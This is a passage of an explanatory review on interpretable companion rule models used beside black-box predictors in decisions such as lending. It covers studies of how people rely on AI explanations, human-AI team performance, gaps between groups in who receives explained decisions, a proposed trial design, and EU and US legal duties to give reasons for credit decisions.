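Chae and colleagues told some participants that the AI was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw the same predictions. The second group made more correct decisions even before seeing explanations, but nearly all of the difference came from people who would later see counterfactual explanations. The kind of explanation can't have affected answers given before people saw it, so chance is a likely cause. The result is therefore weak evidence that a low accuracy figure might make people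 more careful, which could be a useful side effect of a companion's lower accuracy.

More recent results also suggest that explanations do little to help people spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

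People already inclined to rely on an AI may be the ones who use its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who reported relying on the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who reported relying on it less tended to check the underlying evidence. Both correlations were fairly weak. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A companion model's screen should therefore make it easy both to read the rule and to check the applicant's file.

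Giving people the explanations they like can lead to worse decisions. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), people directed a simulated car through a city with an assistant that was wrong about 30% of the time. The 30 participants liked decision trees least of three kinds of explanation and took longest to read them, but made the fewest mistakes in a row with them. In a second experiment with 60 participants, people accepted more wrong advice from a system that chose explanations by preference alone than from one that chose them by both preference and performance. Wrong suggestions in these experiments came with irrelevant features, such as the weather, that participants had learned to look for, whereas real mistakes are rarely so easy to recognise.

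Explanations can still help with some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form of support depended on the task, and that explanations written by a language model worked best for logical reasoning in words. A reader can check each step of such an argument. With a rule such as "more than three prior offences, predict reoffending", a reader can easily check whether the rule fits a person's file, but can't tell from the file whether that person will reoffend.

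### People and models together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of many experiments to compare people working with an AI to the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). It did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

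Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same overall pattern in newer studies of generative AI. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of results where the AI was also tested alone, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but the studies differed in many other ways. The analysis also excluded rule-based aids and simple classifiers, so it provides little direct evidence about companion models.

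The more accurate model can be the better choice even without synergy. Suppose an officer is 80% accurate alone. With a rule that is 82% accurate, she reaches 84%, which is synergy because it beats both her and the rule alone. With a black box that is 90% accurate, she reaches only 88%, which isn't synergy, but the bank still gets more correct decisions. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", where a large advantage for the AI could lead people to correct it less. A less accurate rule might keep an officer more alert, but she would have to catch enough extra errors to make up for the rule's lower accuracy.

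Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session, no practice, about 30 cases and no feedback on which answers were right. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

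Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and none randomly varied it, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, feedback suits companion models well. A short rule list applies the same few rules repeatedly, so a user who saw the outcomes could learn where each rule tends to fail. A user of an unexplained black box has no repeated reasons to learn from in this way.

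Lending makes this kind of learning difficult. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a customer repays, and never finds out whether someone the bank refused would have repaid. She could become confident in a rule that leads her to refuse people wrongly, because she would never see those mistakes. A bank can partly compensate by training officers on past loans with known outcomes, but those loans went only to people it approved.

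### The effect of having control

Letting people choose could affect how much they rely on a model even if it doesn't help them choose well. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use algorithms, even ones that outperform them. In a 2018 experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated this test and added an interpretable model. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals and earned more for accurate predictions. Everyone had access to the same model and knew its average error was about 80 bikes. Some saw graphs of how the model used each feature, while others saw only its predictions. Before starting, most participants had to decide whether to use the model:

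| Condition | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| Could not change its predictions | 51.1% |
| Could change them by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% |
| Did not see how it worked | 60.2% |
| Saw how it worked | 63.9% |

Control had a large effect that can't have come from accuracy, because the model was the same. Seeing how the model worked had no significant effect. Participants who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors on average, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that it would take 1,289 participants to test such a small effect reliably. The experiment measured behavior, so it shows that control increased reliance but doesn't show whether it also increased trust.

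People also predicted better when they could change the model's predictions. The average error was 128 bikes for people who couldn't change them and 110 for those who could change them by up to 50. This was probably because more people in the second group used the model, which predicted better than they did. The changes themselves usually made predictions worse. A third group, who could make changes of any size, had an average error of 100, still above the model's 80.

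A companion model lets users choose between two predictions but not edit either. The closest evidence on this kind of choice comes from business forecasting. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who can choose the forecasting model are often more satisfied and make fewer changes to its forecasts. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best. This skill is less useful with a companion model, where the two options may differ in accuracy by only a point or two.

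If control makes people more willing to use either prediction, it will help those who would otherwise ignore both and decide less accurately alone. But it could harm a bank whose officers already follow the black box, because they would start replacing some of its predictions with less accurate ones from the rules, unless they also learned to pick the right cases.

Letting users choose may not lead to sound reliance. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites evidence that whether people accept advice depends largely on how confident they are in their own judgement. An officer may then accept a rule because she is unsure about an applicant, whether or not the rule is reliable for that kind of person. The paper proposes training a model to give advice suited to each person's pattern of accepting and rejecting it. In principle, developers could train a companion this way,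 but they would need records of real users' choices.

Users' accounts of why they are confident may not help either. Feedback on outcomes appears to change behaviour more reliably than interpretability does. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) measured how far people moved their estimates towards an AI's prediction. Feedback consistently increased this movement, while interpretability had a modest effect that depended on details of the analysis.

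### A trial of companion models

AUTAC measures none of these effects, so a list with a higher score could still lead to worse decisions if people noticed fewer of its mistakes.

An adequate trial would randomly assign loan officers to one of four groups:

| Group | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Black box only | The black box's prediction for every applicant |
| Rule only | The companion's prediction and rule for every applicant |
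| Fixed division | The rule where it loses little accuracy, and the black box elsewhere |
| Free choice | Either prediction, chosen separately for each applicant |

Every officer would make the final decision and could override any prediction. The trial should assign officers, rather than individual applicants, to the groups, because an officer who has read the rules will remember them when she sees the black box's next prediction. For the rule-only group, the list would need a final rule that applies to any applicant not covered by the earlier rules.

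Officers should record their own judgement before seeing a prediction, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether they followed the advice or already agreed with it. Recording a judgement first might make officers think more carefully, so some in each group should skip this step. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, asking for a first judgement made no clear difference to accuracy.

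The trial also needs enough cases on which the rule and the black box disagree, since only there does the choice between them change the prediction. If they disagree about 10% of applicants, an officer who judges 40 will see only about four such cases. Researchers could instead give each officer 20 cases of disagreement and 20 of agreement, then weight the results to match the usual mix. Suppose an officer is right about 60% of the first kind and 92% of the second. Her accuracy in ordinary work would be

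0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 92% = 88.8%

and not the 76% she scored in the trial. The cases of agreement still matter, because both models can be wrong about the same applicant and only the officer can then correct them. The drawback of this design is that both models make more mistakes than usual, which could teach officers to distrust them. A trial with enough time should use the natural mix and more cases.

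Researchers should score every final decision against the outcome and record the officer's first judgement, both predictions, and which one she chose. They should compare the groups on all applicants, not only those for whom officers accepted a rule, because officers might accept rules mainly in easy cases. Researchers could also use the records to calculate the best accuracy officers could have reached, and so distinguish using rules too often from using them for the wrong applicants.

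The trial would have to be fairly large. Detecting a difference between 87% and 90% accuracy with 80% probability takes about 1,770 decisions per group if the decisions are independent. They won't be, because some officers are better than others. With 40 decisions per officer and a modest correlation of 0.05 among each officer's results, each group needs about 130 officers, or 520 in total.

Half the officers in each group could learn the outcome after every case, to test whether feedback makes explanations more useful. A fifth group could receive the predictions that the free-choice group picked, without choosing for themselves. If the fifth group made worse final decisions than the free-choice group, having the choice would itself have improved decisions.

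The stakes should be real. A first stage could use past loans and pay officers for each right decision. A second could randomly assign the same systems to officers who handle new applications, where a mistake costs the bank money and may deny someone a loan they could have repaid. To measure how often officers refuse people who would have repaid, the bank would have to approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

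## Who receives explained decisions

Pan and colleagues designed companion models for the person making the decision. When a loan officer chooses the black box's prediction, the applicant also gets no explanation, despite having no part in the choice. The applicant may not know that an explained prediction was available.

A loan officer and an applicant have only partly overlapping interests in an explained decision. The officer wants to decide well and be able to defend her decisions. An applicant who gets the loan has little use for an explanation, but one who is refused may want to know what to change or how to appeal. Applicants also bear most of the harm if a less accurate rule wrongly turns them down. The argument for letting users choose is strongest when the user is also the person being judged, such as a patient comparing two predictions about her own health, because she gets the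 explanation and would also be the one harmed by an error.

A bank could let applicants choose, but for those who knew the rules, the choice would really be a second chance at a loan.

### Gaps between groups

Some applicants cannot get an explained prediction, no matter who makes the choice. Jabbar Zare and colleagues define a group's interpretability coverage as the share of its members whose cases are decided by the interpretable part of the model. The interpretability coverage disparity (ICD) is the difference between the highest and lowest coverage among the groups.

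Suppose a bank has 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B. Its rules decide 480 cases in A (80%) and 220 in B (55%). Overall transparency is 70%, and the ICD is 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

The ICD does not depend on what the models predict, so it can miss differences that matter to applicants. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, the bank refuses 50 in each group, and the rules decide 70 cases in each. The ICD is zero, even if the rules decide only 20 of the 50 refusals in one group and all 50 in the other. A bank should therefore also compare the groups' coverage among the applicants it refuses.

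The ICD can also be small even when coverage differs between subgroups. If rules decide 80% of cases for young men and older women but 20% for young women and older men, and the four groups are the same size, coverage is 50% for each gender and each age group. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave combined groups like these to future work.

### How large the gaps are

To measure the ICD, Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained companion rule lists (CRL), Wang's hybrid rule sets and both versions of HybridCORELS on the COMPAS, Adult income and employment data. They compared groups by age, gender and race. They ran each method at ten settings, chosen to produce different levels of transparency. For each setting, they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same records with some repeated and others left out.

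They then removed duplicates, sorted the models into four bands of transparency, and kept those whose accuracy was within about 1% of the best in their band. This left many models that a bank could reasonably have chosen. They measured the gaps on the 20% of records held out from training.

Nearly every combination of method, dataset and attribute produced substantial gaps between groups. In several, the ICD approached 1.0, meaning the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. Gaps usually rose and then fell as the rules decided a larger share of cases, and were largest when that share was between 25% and 75%. For CRL, this pattern was statistically significant in 67% of dataset-attribute combinations, and in all of them when the researchers also kept models within 5% of the best.

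Part of this pattern is arithmetic. With two groups of equal size and 10% transparency, the gap can't exceed 20 points, even if one group gets every explained decision. At 50% transparency, it can reach 100. So when a model explains few decisions, a small ICD is weak evidence that it distributes explained decisions fairly.

On COMPAS, hybrid rule sets generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of the other racial groups. Jabbar Zare and colleagues haven't established why, but the COMPAS rule list they reprint suggests one possible reason. Two of its three rules predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes. The other predicts reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. No defendant under 24 satisfies any rule, so a random forest makes all the predictions for that age group.

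A list like this gives fewer explained decisions to any group whose members are younger or have longer criminal records. Age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so racial gaps can arise even if no rule mentions race.

Lower coverage isn't always worse for a group, because a bank that extended its rules to harder cases would give more people reasons but make more mistakes. Jabbar Zare and colleagues haven't tested whether higher coverage helps people understand decisions.

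### Whether a particular person gets a reason

Two people from the same group can also be treated differently for no good reason. For each person, Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculate the interpretability coverage frequency (ICF), the share of near-equally accurate models in which the interpretable part decides that person's case. They then define interpretability coverage arbitrariness as

ICA = 1 − 2|ICF − ½|

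If 50 of 100 such models cover an applicant, the ICF is 0.5 and the ICA is 1, the maximum. If 90 cover the applicant, the ICA is 0.2. The ICA is 0 if all or none do, so a low ICA means only that the models mostly treat the applicant the same way. An applicant whom every model sends to the black box has an ICA of 0 but never receives an explanation.

Arbitrariness was also highest at intermediate transparency for all four methods. This is again partly arithmetic, since the average ICA can't exceed 0.2 when the models cover an average of 10% of people. At 50%, the average ICA could still be low if every model covered the same half, but the models often covered different people.

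### Limiting the gap

Since equally accurate models can have very different gaps, a designer can look for one with a small gap. Jabbar Zare and colleagues added this requirement to HybridCORELS, which already rejects any list that covers too few cases. When the search finds a list with a better score, it now also calculates the ICD on the training data, and the list becomes the new best only if the ICD is within a chosen limit.

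With a limit of 0.05, gaps on new cases became much smaller and varied less between models. Accuracy rose or fell only slightly, depending on the setting. The lists had at most a few more rules. On COMPAS, accuracy stayed stable even when the researchers limited the gap between men and women to 0.01.

The limit on the gap in coverage between groups doesn't determine how a bank closes it. A bank with coverage of 80% for one group and 55% for another could raise the lower figure to 78% or bring both to 60%. Only a minimum transparency above 60% rules out the second option, so a designer who wants to help the less-covered group should set both limits carefully.

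A smaller coverage gap often came with smaller gaps between groups in the predictions. The equal-opportunity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of actual positives (on COMPAS, people who reoffend) that a model labels positive. Among the most transparent models from the black-box-first version of HybridCORELS, tightening the coverage limit from 0.25 to 0.05 cut the average equal-opportunity gap between men and women from about 0.25 to about 0.18. The average gap between the shares of all men and all women predicted to reoffend fell from about 0.22 to 0.16.

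If such a model had correctly flagged 70% of the men and 45% of the women who reoffended, either raising the women's rate to 52% or lowering the men's to 63% would produce the smaller equal-opportunity gap. These changes would affect defendants very differently, but they can't be distinguished by the size of the gap. The improvement was also modest when Jabbar Zare and colleagues averaged over all levels of transparency, and it was inconsistent across datasets.

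The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness. It constrains how many people in each group are covered, but not which ones. Two models could each cover 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women but have only 20 men and 20 women in common. Both would have an ICD of zero, yet 80 people in each group would get an explained decision from only one of the models. Arbitrariness is also harder to limit in training, because it depends on a whole set of models and the search builds only one.

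### What the user's choice adds

Jabbar Zare and colleagues counted a case as explained whenever a companion rule covered it. They didn't test users, so what follows is inference. With a real companion model, the rules determine who can be offered an explained decision, and the user's choices determine who gets one. The share of a group with explained decisions is its coverage multiplied by how often officers accept a rule for the people covered:

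| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a rule | 80% | 55% |
| Rule accepted when available | 90% | 60% |
| Decision explained | 72% | 33% |

Here, officers' choices widen the gap from 25 points to 39, but different choices could narrow it. If officers accepted rules for 55% of the covered applicants in A and 80% of those in B, 44% of each group would receive explained decisions.

An officer can create a gap without being prejudiced. Suppose the first rule in a list covers 60% of group A and 20% of group B, and the second adds 10% of A and 50% of B. The full list covers 70% of each group, so its ICD is zero. An officer who stops after the first rule because it is more accurate creates a gap of 40 points. A designer would therefore have to limit the gap after every rule where a user might stop, not only for the full list.

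Choosing case by case can produce gaps in other ways. An officer who saves explained decisions for customers likely to appeal will mostly give them to people who know how to appeal. No limit set during training can prevent this, so the bank would have to compare acceptance rates between groups once the system is in use.

Measuring these gaps requires data on which groups people belong to, and that data can be sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows more organisations that use AI systems to process special categories of personal data. They may do so in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards.

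### Legal duties in the EU

An organisation can offer its staff an unexplained prediction only if it can still meet its legal duties to the person being assessed. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

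In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and supplied information that suggested her credit was very good.

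The court ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complicated. Handing over a formula or describing every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand such an explanation. A company that says the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

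This ruling doesn't require an interpretable model. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A bank can find this out from a black box by, for example, changing an applicant's income and running the model again. This explanation is post hoc, but it accurately describes how the black box itself behaves.

Giving a surrogate's rule as the reason is riskier, because the bank didn't use the surrogate to make the decision. LORE's suggested changes have the same weakness unless the bank checks them on the black box. Giving a companion's rule as the reason for a black-box decision would probably break the requirement, since the rule played no part in the decision. These are inferences from the ruling, which doesn't assess particular explanation methods.

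Letting a loan officer choose between models complicates even an accurate explanation. A bank might tell an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, but that may be false if the officer could use the other model next time. The officer's choice of model is arguably part of the procedure actually applied, so the bank may have to explain that choice too.

The GDPR right may apply even when an officer makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in 2023 the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. The right may therefore still apply if the officer nearly always follows one of the two predictions, but it might not if she really weighs the application herself.

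Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions with more human involvement. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. With a companion model, the bank would presumably have to reveal which prediction the officer used. A post hoc explanation might help identify the main elements if it described them accurately.

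It is less clear whom Article 86 protects today. The consolidated text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the European Union has postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk and the main requirements for them until 2 December 2027. The delay covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right yet.

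The Act also exempts operators of systems already in use by December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. A bank that keeps its present black box unchanged may therefore have no duties to applicants under Article 86 for years, though its GDPR duties already apply.

### Legal duties in US credit

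Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, according to the regulation as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* Lenders don't have to give reasons to applicants who get the credit they asked for.

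The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how long would have been enough. A companion's rule would tell the applicant considerably more.

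The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the main factors. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. If an applicant has 10 points for income against an average of 25, and 18 for length of residence against an average of 20, income is the first reason to give. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

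A random forest doesn't award points for each factor, so a lender would need a post hoc method such as SHAP. The commentary doesn't exclude these methods, and they could probably satisfy it if they found the real principal factors, but that is hard to show. A surrogate that reproduces the prediction by using different factors would not satisfy the commentary.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* summarises a 2022 CFPB circular that required lenders to give specific reasons even if their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular, and a later one on sample reasons, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawals removed the agency's interpretation but left the regulation's requirements in place.

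According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the regulation stopped including disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, on 21 July 2026. A lender whose rules unintentionally give one group fewer explained decisions is therefore less likely to face a challenge under the regulation.

When a system combines a score with human judgement, the commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the part of the system that the applicant failed. If the score is inconclusive and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both parts. This suggests that, with a companion model, an officer who refuses an applicant under the companion's rule should give that rule's conditions, and one who follows the black box should give the black box's main factors. If she weighed both predictions,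 she may have to give reasons from both. A bank that doesn't record which prediction its officers used can't reliably write an accurate notice.

US lenders must give reasons to everyone they refuse, so a companion's coverage affects whether a refused applicant receives the rule that decided their case or a post hoc list of factors. Jabbar Zare and colleagues cite earlier research in which the quality of post hoc explanations also differed between demographic groups. A bank that uses these explanations for everyone its rules don't cover would therefore have to check whether they are equally accurate for each group.
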